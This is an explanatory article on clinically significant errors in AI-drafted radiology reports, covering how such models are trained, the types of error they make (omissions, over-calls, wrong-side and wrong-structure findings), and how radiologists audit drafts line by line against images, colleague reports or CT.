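# Clinically significant errors in AI-drafted radiology reports and how radiologists find them

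## What an AI-drafted radiology report is and what counts as an error

A radiology report is the written interpretation of an imaging examination, such as an X-ray (radiograph), a CT scan or an MRI scan. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading these images, writes it for the doctor who asked for the examination. AI systems can now write a first draft, which a radiologist compares with the images, corrects and signs as the final report. Many errors in these drafts are harmless, but some are clinically significant, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis, treatment or follow-up.

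### The parts of a report

Most reports have the same few parts. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, includes a suggested format. The relevant clinical information follows the patient's details. Many radiologists head it "indication", and it gives the reason for the examination, e.g. a fall and pain on the outer side of the right foot. The comparison lists any earlier examinations the radiologist looked at. The findings describe what is visible on the images in anatomical and radiological terms. The impression gives the conclusion, which is a specific diagnosis if possible and otherwise a list of alternatives, along with any further tests the radiologist suggests. Findings and impression overlap, so a draft can be right in one and wrong in the other.

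The report should also answer the referring doctor's question, or explain what prevents an answer. Some negative statements therefore matter more than others. After a fall, "no fracture" answers the doctor's question, and radiologists call such a statement a pertinent negative. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), a method that uses a language model to compare two reports finding by finding, places a missing "no pulmonary embolism" in its most urgent tier when the CT scan was done for a suspected blood clot in the lungs. Negative statements that answer no clinical question are routine.

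### How a model learns to write one

The systems that draft reports from images are mostly vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text. The review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. An image encoder turns the image into a set of numerical features. A text decoder then writes the report piece by piece, basing each piece on the image features and the text so far. The models are trained on past examinations paired with the reports that radiologists wrote for them. One widely used chest X-ray collection, MIMIC-CXR, has about 300,000 such pairs. A common first stage of training makes the features of an image more similar to those of its own report and less similar to those of mismatched reports. A later stage trains the model to predict the radiologist's text, adjusting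 its parameters whenever the prediction is off.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), for example, trained the model *MSK-LLaVA* on about 1.2 million bone and joint radiographs from one hospital in Seoul. They first taught an image encoder to tell radiographs with a fracture from those without, then to match radiographs with report text. Next they connected the encoder to a small language model and trained only the connecting layer, then the whole system. The last round of training used 3,000 emergency examinations for which four musculoskeletal radiologists had prepared reports and labels.

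Pairing each image with a whole report can mislead a model. One report may cover both ankles and the spine, while a single radiograph may show only the left ankle. If the report describes a fracture of the right ankle, the model learns to connect that fracture with the image of the left. Lee and colleagues therefore had a second language model cut each report down to what the view should show. That model never saw the images, so it could not check whether a fracture was visible in a given view. The researchers also treated unmentioned findings as absent in their training data, although radiologists leave out many findings they consider unimportant.

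Training a model to predict the radiologist's text rewards resemblance to past reports. It does not test whether each sentence is true of the image, and some developers have added a separate training reward for factual completeness and consistency. Past reports also contain information that no single image can supply, such as the patient's history, changes since the last scan and telephone calls to the ward, and models learn to produce these phrases too. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on one frontal chest radiograph per patient, with no clinical information or earlier images. Some drafts still included comparisons with earlier studies, and one mentioned a conversation with a physician.

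### Three kinds of drafting

"AI-drafted" covers three kinds of task, and the radiologist has different things to check after each. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies, mostly of radiology but also of fields such as endoscopy and pathology. Of these, 61 evaluated reports written from images, 11 evaluated impressions written from existing findings, and 29 evaluated drafting aids and tools that structure reports.

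A system that drafts reports from images interprets them itself, so it can miss an abnormality, invent one or give the wrong location for a real one. The radiologist reviewing the draft can find these errors only by checking the images.

When a system writes the impression from a radiologist's findings, a human has already read the images, so the typical errors are those of a bad summary. *Guidance in Radiology Report Summarization* (2023), a study of such machine-written summaries, lists errors including dropped findings, dropped recommendations for next steps, and additions that the radiologist chose not to include. A reviewer can catch most of these by comparing the impression with the findings, but the comparison won't reveal a fracture that the radiologist overlooked, because it is missing from both. Checking the drafts also takes time. In one impression-drafting study that Huang and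 colleagues review, editing the model's drafts took 18.3 seconds on average, compared with 12.2 for the radiologist baseline.

Restructuring sorts existing text, such as free dictation, under headings or into a template. In principle, this is the easiest task to verify because a reader can compare the output with the source text. A system can still lose or alter content, or put "normal" in a field about which the radiologist dictated nothing.

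Huang and colleagues warn against treating the three tasks as interchangeable, and an error rate for one is a poor guide to the others. The errors described below are mainly from drafts written from images.

### What counts as an error

An error is a mismatch between the draft and some reference, and the choice of reference affects the count. In the study by Lim and colleagues, reviewers judged each report while viewing the radiograph, and the researchers checked individual findings against same-day CT. Corbière and colleagues instead compare a draft with a radiologist's report and count any abnormality that appears only in the draft as an error. A draft is therefore penalized for correctly including a trivial old injury that the radiologist saw but left out.

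Reports are usually compared finding by finding. Corbière and colleagues define a finding as the smallest part of a report that can have a clinical consequence, so "No fracture or dislocation" is two findings. Differences in wording alone are not errors. For example, *ReEvalMed* (2025), a study of how well automatic scores match clinical judgement, includes the pair "new left retrocardiac opacity" and "new opacity behind the heart on the left side", which mean the same thing.

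Three types of error do most of the damage in musculoskeletal drafts:

- Misdescribed anatomy is a real finding on the wrong side, level or structure, or a wrong account of the anatomy itself. In an example from *ReEvalMed*, the reference has old rib fractures on the left and the altered report has them on the right.
- An over-called finding is an abnormality that is not there, or one that the draft makes out to be worse or more certain than it is. Lee and colleagues show the radiographs of a 39-year-old man with a dislocated left shoulder. The draft from Gemma 4, a general-purpose model, had both shoulders dislocated.
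- An omission is a finding or structure that the report should mention and does not. In another of their cases, a 52-year-old woman had broken the base of the right fifth metatarsal, the long bone on the outer edge of the foot. None of the seven models that they compared with MSK-LLaVA reported the fracture, and one model's entire draft was "The bones are unremarkable."

An omission can take the form of a false all-clear, as in that last draft. This is arguably worse than saying nothing, because it leads the referring doctor to think that someone has looked. In the case of the dislocated shoulder, four drafts said there was no dislocation. MSK-LLaVA's own draft mentioned a Hill-Sachs lesion, a dent in the upper arm bone that goes with this kind of dislocation, but left out the dislocation. Corbière and colleagues count an outright denial as one error, a reversal of the finding's status, to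 avoid counting it as both a missing finding and a false statement.

Other schemes classify errors differently. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026), an automatic scoring method for chest X-ray reports, separates false findings, missing findings, and errors in the attributes of a finding that appears in both the AI draft and the reference report. Location is one of the eight attributes, along with severity and size. Huang and colleagues distinguish omission errors from commission errors, which are unsupported additions.

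The remaining attribute errors are less common in most musculoskeletal drafts, though the mix depends on the study. For example, certainty errors outnumbered omissions in the CT reports that Corbière and colleagues used, where a language model had deliberately inserted the errors.

Severity errors give the wrong degree, e.g. a severely enlarged heart where the reference has a mildly enlarged one. Measurement errors give a wrong size or leave out one that matters. Corbière and colleagues flag a size for closer grading when it differs from the reference by more than 20% and by at least 2 mm. Certainty errors state a finding with too much or too little confidence, e.g. "possible fracture" for a definite one. An error that overstates severity or certainty is also an over-call, so two studies may classify the same sentence differently.

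Comparison errors concern change over time. *FineRadScore* (2024), another automatic scoring method, lists the six error categories of ReXVal, a set of 200 chest X-ray studies with error counts by radiologists. One category covers comparisons that the reference does not contain, and another covers omitted changes since an earlier study. In the case of the broken metatarsal, a draft from the medical model Lingshu compared the foot with a "prior exam from 07/2019", although Lee and colleagues had given the model only the current radiographs and an instruction.

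A draft can also contradict itself. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), a study of automatic scoring, classifies this as a critical failure because it undermines clinicians' trust in the report. One draft for a 57-year-old woman with osteoarthritis in both knees described preserved joint spaces and no significant osteoarthritis, then described slight narrowing of the joint space in both knees in the next sentence.

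Studies define "hallucination" differently. Baharoon and colleagues count any abnormal finding absent from the reference, including an invented fracture. Lim and colleagues count only information that nobody could derive from a single frontal radiograph, such as a comparison with an earlier exam, a patient history or a mention of a side view, so an invented fracture would be an ordinary false positive. Hallucination rates from studies that use these different definitions are not comparable.

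### Scores for a whole report

Listing errors one by one is slow, and many studies ask reviewers for a single score per report. The most common scale comes from RADPEER, a programme in which radiologists check one another's work. According to the American College of Radiology's *RADPEER Instructions and FAQ*, a radiologist reading a new examination reviews the previous one of the same area and scores the earlier report from 1 to 3. The reviewer can add a letter to a score of 2 or 3, with "a" meaning the discrepancy is unlikely to be clinically significant and "b" meaning it is likely to be. Scores of 2b, 3a and 3b first go to the department's chair or quality committee. The table gives an example of each score from the College's *RADPEER User Instructions*.

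| Score | Meaning | Musculoskeletal example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer agrees with the report | None needed |
| 2a | Understandable miss, unlikely to be clinically significant | Small tear of a knee collateral ligament |
| 2b | Understandable miss, likely to be clinically significant | Subtle scapholunate separation (a widened gap between two wrist bones) |
| 3a | Miss of something that radiologists should get right most of the time, unlikely to be clinically significant | 2 cm bone cyst on a knee MRI |
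| 3b | Miss of something that radiologists should get right most of the time, likely to be clinically significant | Tear of the lateral meniscus on a knee MRI |

Both misses and over-calls count as errors. One of the programme's examples of a 3b is a skin fold that a radiologist mistook for a collapsed lung in a newborn, who then received a chest tube.

RADPEER fits AI drafts imperfectly. The difference between a score of 2 and a score of 3 depends on how hard a finding is for a human reader, but a model may find different things hard. For example, one draft included the Hill-Sachs lesion but not the dislocated shoulder. A single score also doesn't show how many errors a report has or what type they are.

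Acceptability scales rate how much work a draft needs before a radiologist could use it. Lim and colleagues used four levels. A level 1 report is not acceptable because it gets wrong an abnormality that needs medical attention. Level 2 needs major revision, level 3 needs minor revision, and level 4 is usable as it stands. Their "standard" criterion counts levels 3 and 4 as acceptable, and their "stringent" criterion counts only level 4. Reports written by radiologists passed in 74.3% of ratings by the standard criterion but only 43.5% by the stringent one. Lee and colleagues used nearly the same four levels, and two radiologists settled their disagreements by discussion.

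Acceptability ratings reflect both accuracy and editing effort, so an accurate draft can be marked down for its length. In the study by Lim and colleagues, the median report was 5 words long for the radiologists and 275 for one of the models. A rating of "acceptable after minor revision" means that the reviewer found something to change, and a radiologist who signs without reading closely will not change it.

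### Errors per report and the share of reports with an error

Errors per report is the total number of errors divided by the number of reports, while the share of reports with an error is the number of reports with at least one error divided by the number of reports.

Suppose a reviewer checks ten drafts from system A. Six are clean, two have one error each, one has three and one has five. That makes ten errors, or an average of 1.0 per report, and 40% of the drafts have an error. System B makes one error in every draft, so its average is also 1.0, but 100% of its drafts have an error. A radiologist using A can sign most drafts unchanged but will occasionally get one with several errors, while a radiologist using B has to correct every draft. The share of reports with an error can never exceed the average number of errors per report, because each of those reports contains at least one error.

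Suppose three of A's ten errors are clinically significant and all three are in the worst draft. One could accurately report this as 0.3 significant errors per report, 10% of reports containing a significant error, or 30% of errors being significant.

When several radiologists review each report, errors can be counted per reading as well as per report. In Corbière and colleagues' study, four radiologists reviewed 300 reports, with two reading each one, and logged 1,582 errors over the 600 readings, or 2.6 per reading. Dividing by the 300 reports would give 5.3 and count many errors twice. Most of the percentages in Lim and colleagues' study are based on 1,434 ratings from three radiologists, who each scored the drafts for 478 patients. If only one of the three rates a draft 3b, that draft adds one bad rating out of 1,434. The percentage doesn't show whether the bad ratings fall on the same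 drafts or on different ones.

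## How radiologists audit a draft line by line

Error counts and RADPEER scores depend on radiologists who read the drafts and record what is wrong. This takes time, and many developers skip it. Of the 14 report-writing models that Tran and colleagues surveyed, only four had any human evaluation, typically by two to four radiologists.

In a full audit, the organisers choose the cases and a reference to check the drafts against, and mix AI drafts with radiologists' reports so that reviewers can't tell which is which. The reviewers split each draft into single findings, match each one to the reference, and log the type, line and clinical significance of every mismatch. Then they search for anything the draft leaves out. Most published audits merge or skip some of these steps, which is one reason their error rates are hard to compare.

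### ReXVal and the six error categories

Many audits take their error categories from ReXVal, a chest X-ray dataset that Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023) describe in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*. They needed radiologists' error counts to test whether automatic scores of report quality agree with radiologists.

They picked 50 examinations at random from the test portion of MIMIC-CXR. The original radiologist's report on each examination served as the reference, and the team added four candidate reports to compare with it, which gave 200 pairs. Six board-certified radiologists took part. Each saw the reference at the top of a survey page, with the four candidates below it in random order, and did not know where any candidate came from. For each candidate, the radiologist counted the errors in six categories:

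- a false finding
- an omitted finding
- a wrong location or position
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier study that is not in the reference
- an omitted comparison that describes a change since an earlier study

Each category took two numbers, one for clinically significant errors and one for insignificant errors, so each radiologist entered 12 numbers per candidate.

Each candidate report in ReXVal was a real report on a different examination, not an AI draft. Yu and colleagues searched the training portion of MIMIC-CXR for the report that scored highest against the reference on each of four automatic metrics. This kept the candidates close enough to the reference for reviewers to pinpoint single errors. However, the dataset contains few very bad reports, and its error counts do not measure the error rate of any drafting system. Reviewers saw the reports but not the X-rays,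 so they could not check whether the reference was right.

The automatic scores did worse than the six radiologists. The scores did not reliably detect some clinical errors, including significant ones, according to Harvard Medical School's *How Good Is That AI-Penned Radiology Report?*, a summary of the study for general readers.

### Choosing the cases

A random sample of recent examinations best shows how drafts perform on ordinary work. Lee and colleagues drew 100 emergency examinations at random from their own hospital and 116 from another. Samples this small contain few uncommon findings, so the researchers could draw only loose conclusions about them.

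A study can instead add difficult cases on purpose. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, tested the drafting model MAIRA-X on 600 chest X-ray examinations from the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Half of the examinations matched the mix of patients the researchers expected in practice, and 62 of those 300 patients had at least one catheter or tube. Every patient in the other half had at least one. Both the drafts and the radiologists' own reports were better in the first half, so the error rate over all 600 is probably somewhat higher than the clinic's radiologists would see in daily work.

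Tian, Hartung and colleagues chose 60 chest X-ray examinations for *ReFiSco* (2023), all with a single frontal view and no mention of earlier examinations. Lim and colleagues dropped 19 patients because their original reports contained comparisons. These exclusions are fair to a model that receives only one image, but they leave out comparison with earlier images, a routine part of a radiologist's job. In *FineRadScore*, the 100 examinations that two radiologists annotated came from only 14 people, so a mistake about one person's pacemaker could appear in several drafts and look like several independent errors.

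### Choosing the reference

Reviewers can check a draft against the images, a colleague's report, or a more accurate test such as a same-day CT. A sentence can be correct by one of these references and wrong by another.

Suppose a draft chest X-ray report mentions a small pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The original radiologist's report doesn't mention it, and a reviewer can't see it on the X-ray, but a CT scan two hours later shows it clearly. The effusion is an over-called finding when the draft is checked against the original report or the reviewer's reading, but correct when it is checked against the CT. If the draft had left out the effusion, it would have an omission only when checked against the CT.

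A reviewer can check a draft against the images by reading the examination and comparing the draft with that reading. A South Korean team took this approach in a 2025 study, which AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* summarises. Seven thoracic radiologists judged each report directly, and the team prepared no reference reports. This avoids penalising a draft for including a real finding that the original radiologist left out, but the reviewer's own reading isn't written down, so another reviewer may judge the draft against a different one.

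**A colleague's report** is the easiest reference to use because it already exists and a reviewer can compare two texts faster than they can read a scan. But radiologists' reports contain errors too. When Sharma and colleagues had radiologists review the original reports alongside the drafts, the reviewers found something to correct in about 15% of the originals. If a draft disagrees with an incorrect report, the audit counts the disagreement against the draft.

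Some researchers prepare a better reference to check drafts against. For their own hospital's cases, Lee and colleagues had two musculoskeletal radiologists agree on which findings were present, using the radiographs and any follow-up imaging. For the outside hospital's cases, the radiologists had the radiographs and original reports but no CT or MRI scans or clinical records. This affects what counts as a miss. A hairline fracture may be invisible on the day of the injury and obvious two weeks later, so a day-one draft with "no fracture" would count as an error at Lee's hospital if there was a follow-up scan, but would probably pass at the outside hospital.

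CT shows many abnormalities that a chest X-ray does not. In the study by Lim and colleagues, the original radiologists read 156 of the 478 X-rays as normal, but only 78 of the same patients had a normal CT scan. CT showed fluid around the heart in 59 patients, and none of the original X-ray reports mentioned it. Lim and colleagues point out that X-rays are poor at showing some of the abnormalities on their list, so comparison with CT makes X-ray readers look less sensitive than they are. A finding counted as a miss may have been impossible to see on the X-ray. CT is still the best way to check whether a draft was right about the patient, rather than whether it agreed with another reader of the same X-ray.

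The CT scan also has to show the patient in the same state as the X-ray, because fluid can build up or drain away within hours. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, which compared a commercial AI system with one emergency physician, included only scans within four hours of the X-ray and excluded patients who had an intervention that could alter the images. It also included a check with a two-hour limit.

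An audit that uses CT as the reference can include only patients who had a CT scan, and doctors don't order one for everybody. The same researchers warn that the AI output was available in the hospital's image system and may have influenced who was scanned. If so, patients whose abnormalities the AI missed were less likely to get a scan and enter the study, which would make the AI look more accurate. Lim and colleagues describe a similar bias in favour of the original radiologists, some of whom may have seen the CT scan before they finalised the X-ray report.

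### Hiding which reports came from AI

Reviewers who know that a computer wrote a report may be stricter with it or more trusting. Organisers therefore hide where each report came from and shuffle the reports. Lim and colleagues showed each reviewer six reports per X-ray, five from models and one from a radiologist, in random order.

Showing a reviewer all the versions together makes comparison easy, but one report can affect how the reviewer judges another. If one of the six mentions a collapsed lung, the reviewer will look for it and then notice that another report omits it. Tian and colleagues avoided this by showing each of their four radiologists all 60 X-rays with only one report for each, drawn at random from those by two models and the original radiologist. Because no reviewer judged two reports on the same X-ray, a strict reviewer or a run of hard cases can distort the comparison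 more easily.

Blinding is rarely complete, because reviewers can recognise a report's source by its style. In Lim and colleagues' study, one of the three reviewers consistently gave the wordiest model's list-like reports lower scores for clarity. Those scores concerned language, but a reviewer who recognises a model's style may also judge its accuracy more harshly.

The radiologists' reports also serve as a baseline. A 15% error rate looks less bad for a drafting system when the human reports had about the same rate. Lee and colleagues had radiologists rate only the drafts from their own model, MSK-LLaVA, so their result has no human baseline.

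Hospitals use similar precautions when they audit reports that radiologists have already signed. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, a study in a 12-hospital US system, the researchers sampled examinations at random, with equal numbers from each radiologist. The raters did not know who had read an examination or whether that person had used an AI draft, and they never rated their own work. This kind of audit measures the errors that remain after a radiologist has edited the draft, not the errors in the original draft.

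### Splitting and matching the findings

The reviewers next break each report into single findings. A radiologist may write "No focal consolidation. No pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." as three sentences or combine them into one, so if a draft leaves them out, an audit that counts sentences could record one omission or three. *FineRadScore* avoids this problem by checking only whether a reviewer inserted anything into a report.

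The radiologist then looks for a match in the reference for each finding in the draft. Sharma and colleagues told their reviewers to disregard stylistic preferences. Software is worse at ignoring differences in style. In a test for *FineRadScore*, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus compared reports with paraphrases that had the same meaning. No corrections were needed, but GPT-4 made 0.75 per report and Claude 3 Opus made 3.5. The models labelled most of these corrections as not actionable.

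Matching also needs a rule for findings that are partly right. Corbière and colleagues match a finding in the wrong part of the right organ and log one location error, but treat a finding in another organ as a separate finding. Hedged statements need a rule too. Lee and colleagues used a language model to reduce each draft to six yes-or-no answers, such as whether there is a fracture, counting "possible fracture" as a yes and silence as a no. These answers agreed with radiologists' reading of the same drafts in 598 of 600 comparisons. But they don't record where the fracture is, so a draft that puts a real fracture in the wrong ankle still gets a correct "yes" for fracture. Catching that error requires reading the full text. Two radiologists who did so found a fracture on the wrong side in one of MSK-LLaVA's drafts.

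For each mismatch, the reviewer logs the type, the line and whether the error is clinically significant. The list of types has grown since ReXVal. *ReXErr* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists 12, based on consultations with three board-certified radiologists and a study of annotated drafts from a recent model. It adds wrong measurements, errors about medical devices, repetitions, contradictions and typing errors like those humans make. In one example, changing a single letter moves the end of a breathing tube from 4.3 cm to 4.3 mm above the point where the windpipe divides.

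Some errors fit more than one type. *Beyond Scalar Scores* requires exactly one label per error, while *FineRadScore* allows several categories on one line. Adding up the labels will give a higher total under the second rule, even if the reviewers found the same mistakes.

### Correcting the draft line by line

Reviewers can correct the draft and count the corrections instead of counting errors in categories. Tian and colleagues used this format in 2023. Their radiologists went through each report line by line while looking at the X-ray. They could leave a line alone, delete it, replace it or insert a new one. They also graded each line on a five-step scale: "No error", "Not actionable", "Actionable nonurgent error", "Urgent error" or "Emergent error".

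*FineRadScore* (2024) builds on this format. For its new dataset, a chest X-ray model wrote the findings for 100 examinations and GPT-4 summarised them into impressions. Two radiologists then corrected both while viewing all the images from each examination. The researchers treated findings and impressions as separate reports, so an invented abnormality that GPT-4 carried over into the impression would count twice. They also added a sixth grade, "Invalid comparison", for references to earlier scans that the model could not have seen. If a line contained an invalid comparison and another error, the radiologist graded only the other error.

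The scoring method uses a language model in place of the radiologist. The model compares a draft with a reference report and lists the fewest deletions, replacements and insertions needed to make the draft's content match. It gives each correction a severity grade and a comment. The number of wrong lines indicates how long a radiologist would need to fix the draft, and the severity grades indicate what could happen to the patient if the errors were not corrected.

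The number of corrections depends partly on how the reviewer edits, as the researchers found when they compared GPT-4 with the radiologists. A radiologist would sometimes delete a wrong line and insert a correct one elsewhere, which counted as two corrections. GPT-4 often rewrote the line in one step, which counted as one, though the final text could be the same. Largely for this reason, GPT-4 inserted a line in only 69% of the reports in the new dataset where a radiologist had done so.

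### Searching for what the draft leaves out

Checking a draft line by line tests only what it includes, so it can miss findings the draft leaves out. The method in *ReXErr* labels every sentence as correct, wrong or neutral, and none of its 12 error types covers a finding missing from the report. The closest type is a false negation, where the report lists a finding as absent when it is present.

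An audit therefore needs a second pass that starts from the reference. With a written reference, the reviewer checks each of its findings against the draft and logs any that are missing. If the images are the reference, the reviewer goes through the anatomy in a fixed order and checks whether the draft covers each structure. A checklist helps with this. Lim and colleagues checked every CT scan for 15 predefined abnormalities, but only after the reviewers had finished rating the reports.

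Sharma and colleagues distinguished omissions from other errors by the kind of edit that would fix the report. An omission needs a new sentence about a finding or device that the report doesn't mention. A "sentence error" needs only a change to existing text, which includes removing an invented finding. One report described a collapsed left lung, and a reviewer added a sentence about a flattened heart border that raised the possibility of a tension pneumothorax, an emergency in which trapped air presses on the heart. The reviewer logged a critical omission. Another report gave the position of a catheter, and the reviewer added that its tip was looped back on itself and needed repositioning. This counted as a sentence error because the report already mentioned the catheter. A count of omissions would therefore exclude the second report, even though it also lacked urgent information.

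### An invented example: MRI of a right knee

In this invented case, a patient has an MRI scan of the right knee after a twisting injury. The reviewer compares the draft's six statements, structure by structure, with the reference, which is the true state of the knee.

| Structure | Reference | Draft | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menisci (the two cartilage pads between the thigh bone and the shin bone) | Tear of the posterior horn (back part) of the medial (inner) meniscus; lateral (outer) meniscus normal | Tear of the posterior horn of the lateral meniscus | Location error, or an over-call plus an omission |
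| Anterior cruciate ligament | Intact | Partial tear | Over-call |
| Posterior cruciate ligament | Intact | Intact | None |
| Medial collateral ligament (inner side of the knee) | Low-grade sprain | Not mentioned | Omission |
| Cartilage behind the kneecap | 1 cm full-thickness defect | Preserved | Omission, written as a false all-clear |
| Joint fluid | Small effusion | Small effusion | None |
| Bones | No fracture | No fracture | None |

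The reviewer goes down the draft and finds that three of its six statements are wrong, the ones about the meniscus, the anterior cruciate ligament and the cartilage. The reviewer finds the medial collateral ligament sprain only on the second pass, because the draft doesn't mention that ligament.

The draft has four or five errors, depending on how one counts the meniscal tear. The tear is real, and the draft gets its type and horn right but puts it in the wrong meniscus. If this counts as one location error, the total is four. If the two menisci count as separate structures, the draft makes two errors, reporting a tear in a healthy meniscus and missing the tear in the other, and the total is five.

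In ReXVal's categories, the first count is one wrong location, one false finding and two omissions. The second is two false findings, three omissions and no location errors. An audit that always used the second rule could find almost no location errors in a model that regularly confuses the two menisci. The line-by-line format gives the same totals, four and five. If the reviewer replaces "lateral" with "medial", the draft needs three replacements and one insertion in all. If the reviewer deletes the meniscus line and inserts a new one, it needs one deletion, two replacements and two insertions.

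The cartilage counts once in either case, as a single reversal.

Both totals are defensible, but the reviewers should choose a counting rule before they start and publish it with the results. Counting one location error describes the model's mistake better, since the model evidently detected a tear. Counting two errors better reflects the consequence for the surgeon, who might operate on the wrong side of the joint.

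If the reference is instead a report by a colleague who left out the low-grade sprain as too minor to mention, the draft's omission of the sprain no longer counts as an error, and the total falls to three or four. If the colleague also left out the small effusion, the draft's correct statement about it counts as an over-call, and the total returns to four or five.

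## Misdescribed anatomy

The draft for the invented knee MRI described the right kind of tear but placed it in the wrong meniscus. Errors like this are easy to overlook because the sentence reads normally and the abnormality is real. They can also do serious harm. In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models can judge positions on CT. The researchers point out that radiologists' own location errors have led to wrong-side procedures and wrong-level spine surgery.

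### The forms and how a reviewer checks for them

A reviewer can catch a wrong-side error on a radiograph by comparing the draft with the L or R marker on the image. CT and MRI slices are normally shown as if viewed from the patient's feet, so the patient's right is on the left of the screen. The liver is a useful check because it is on the right in nearly everyone. When an examination covers both feet or both shoulders, the reviewer has to check the normal side too, because a draft can report a one-sided finding on both sides.

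Wrong-level errors are a particular problem in the spine because neighbouring vertebrae look alike. To check the level, the reviewer usually counts down from the second neck vertebra, which has a distinctive shape, or up from the sacrum at the base of the spine. Some people have one more or one fewer lumbar vertebra than usual, so a count from the sacrum alone can be off by one.

*Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), a study of automatic checks on cancer scan reports, uses the term "site swap" for several location errors, including writing "upper" for "lower" and naming the lining of the lung instead of the lung itself. In the knee, the fibula (the thin bone beside the shin bone) marks the outer side and helps tell the two menisci apart.

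A draft can also name the wrong structure, such as the scaphoid instead of the capitate, another small wrist bone. It helps if the reviewer finds the abnormality on the images and names the structure before reading the draft's name for it. The reviewer checks sizes by repeating the measurement on the same image and confirming the unit.

A draft may contradict the patient's sex or surgical history, for example by describing a normal gallbladder in someone who has had theirs removed or mentioning a hysterectomy (removal of the womb) in a man. Reviewers can catch many of these errors by checking those details before they open the images.

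A reviewer can also find contradictions between lines without the images, by comparing each line of the impression with the findings it rests on. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* gives language models the same task. The model reads the findings and the conclusion and picks one of six labels, such as a left-right swap, a site swap or no error. This comparison shows that two lines disagree, but not which one is right, and it can't detect an error that both lines share.

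### Training on text about anatomy outside the image

One cause of these errors is the mismatch, described earlier, between a single radiograph and a report on several regions. Lee and colleagues used a language model to cut each report down to one view in two stages. First, the model expanded the radiologist's abbreviated report and kept only the findings about the body part in question. It then received this text, the name of the view, such as "Ankle Lt. AP" (the left ankle from the front), and a list of the structures that the view should show clearly or in part.

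The instructions told the model to drop findings outside the area being described or on the other side of the body. If the report described a fracture only in the right ankle, the model had to treat the left ankle's radiograph as not showing it. It also had to drop findings that the view doesn't show reliably, such as the backward tilt of a broken bone on a front view. In the researchers' example, the report describes a displaced fracture of the right ankle, with thin bones and severe osteoarthritis in both ankles. The text for the left ankle mentions the thin bones and osteoarthritis but not the fracture.

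The language model had no access to the images, so it could rely only on what a view usually shows. If its rewritten text mentions a fracture that isn't visible on a particular radiograph, the drafting model still learns to report such fractures. The language model's input also included a same-day CT or MRI report for about 1.6% of the radiographs. The researchers told it to leave out anything that only those scans could show, but they did not measure how often it failed to.

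Nobody knows how much the rewriting helped, because Lee and colleagues lacked the computing power to train a second version without it. Their finished model still put a fracture on the wrong side in one of 100 drafts.

The model also could not learn to tell left from right by the shape of the bones. The researchers had randomly flipped the training images, a common way to add variety, and a mirrored left hand looks like a right hand. The model instead received the side as text along with the images. If the hospital's system labels an examination with the wrong side, the draft will probably repeat the mistake.

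A similar mismatch can arise when a system looks up reports on similar past examinations and gives them to the model as context for a draft. According to *AR-RRG* (2026), which presents a chest X-ray system of this kind, whole past reports often contain findings from several regions, and the irrelevant ones can lead to repetition and invented abnormalities. One remedy is to look up short phrases instead of whole reports.

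### Writing what reports usually say

Reports are repetitive, and a model can write a plausible one with little use of the image. In an extreme case from the 2026 audit by Corbière and colleagues, Merlin, a model for abdominal CT, mentioned a hysterectomy in its drafts for 84% of 5,125 test studies. The rate was 86% in studies of men, identified by a prostate in the reference report, so the statement evidently did not come from the images. On a second collection of abdominal and pelvic scans, Merlin mentioned a hysterectomy in 76% of the studies with a prostate in the reference. On both collections, more than 90% of the significant claims that Merlin made without support from the reference were about surgical removals.

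A model that relies on typical text may report a hysterectomy in a man, which is easy to spot. The same reliance is harder to notice when the usual statement is plausible, e.g. that the liver is to the right of the stomach. Wolf and colleagues tested for this by randomly rotating and flipping 4,878 abdominal CT slices and asking four general-purpose models yes-or-no questions such as "Is the left kidney below the stomach?" All four scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

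The researchers then scored the left-right answers against normal human anatomy instead of the image. GPT-4o was right 75.7% of the time by this standard, compared with 50.6% against the image. In another version, they put letters on the two organs and asked about the letters without naming the organs, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose above 85%. Labelling the organs while still naming them raised the best model's score only to about 60%. GPT-4o could compare positions in a picture, but it tended to answer from textbook anatomy once the question named the organs.

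This explanation doesn't fit every model. Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro did not do well even on blank images with two markers, so they seem to have had trouble with positions in general. The test also used models from 2024 and 2025, none trained specifically for medicine, and slices in orientations that radiologists rarely see.

Training models on medical data may not be enough to prevent these errors. *RAU* (2025), which presents a method for recognising anatomy using a reference image, reports that several medical models did poorly at this task. One was Lingshu, which also wrote some of the faulty musculoskeletal drafts described earlier.

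Models can also misname structures on a radiograph. In *Comparative evaluation of radiological anatomy knowledge and accuracy*, Sivri, Ozden and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 to name 196 numbered structures on 30 radiographs. Accuracy ranged from 47% to 86%, depending on the model and whether it reasoned step by step first. Average accuracy was 89% for the knee but only about 52% for the shoulder and hand, and 45% for the neck.

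Some mistakes followed a pattern. On 4 of the 24 hand and wrist questions, the models listed the wrist bones in textbook order instead of naming the numbered ones. For example, when the numbers marked the trapezoid and the capitate, ChatGPT-5 answered with the scaphoid and the lunate, which come first in that order. In the skull, models sometimes named the bone in front of a sinus instead of the sinus. Newer models may well do better, but a reviewer can still watch for a familiar name in place of the correct one.

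### How often the details are right

Corbière and colleagues also measured how well models describe the findings they report. The five best chest X-ray models diagnosed 74% to 91% of the significant findings they described without an error serious enough to change the patient's management. For the five best CT models, tested on abdominal scans, the range was 64% to 82%. Diagnosis here covers what the abnormality is, including its subtype, age and cause.

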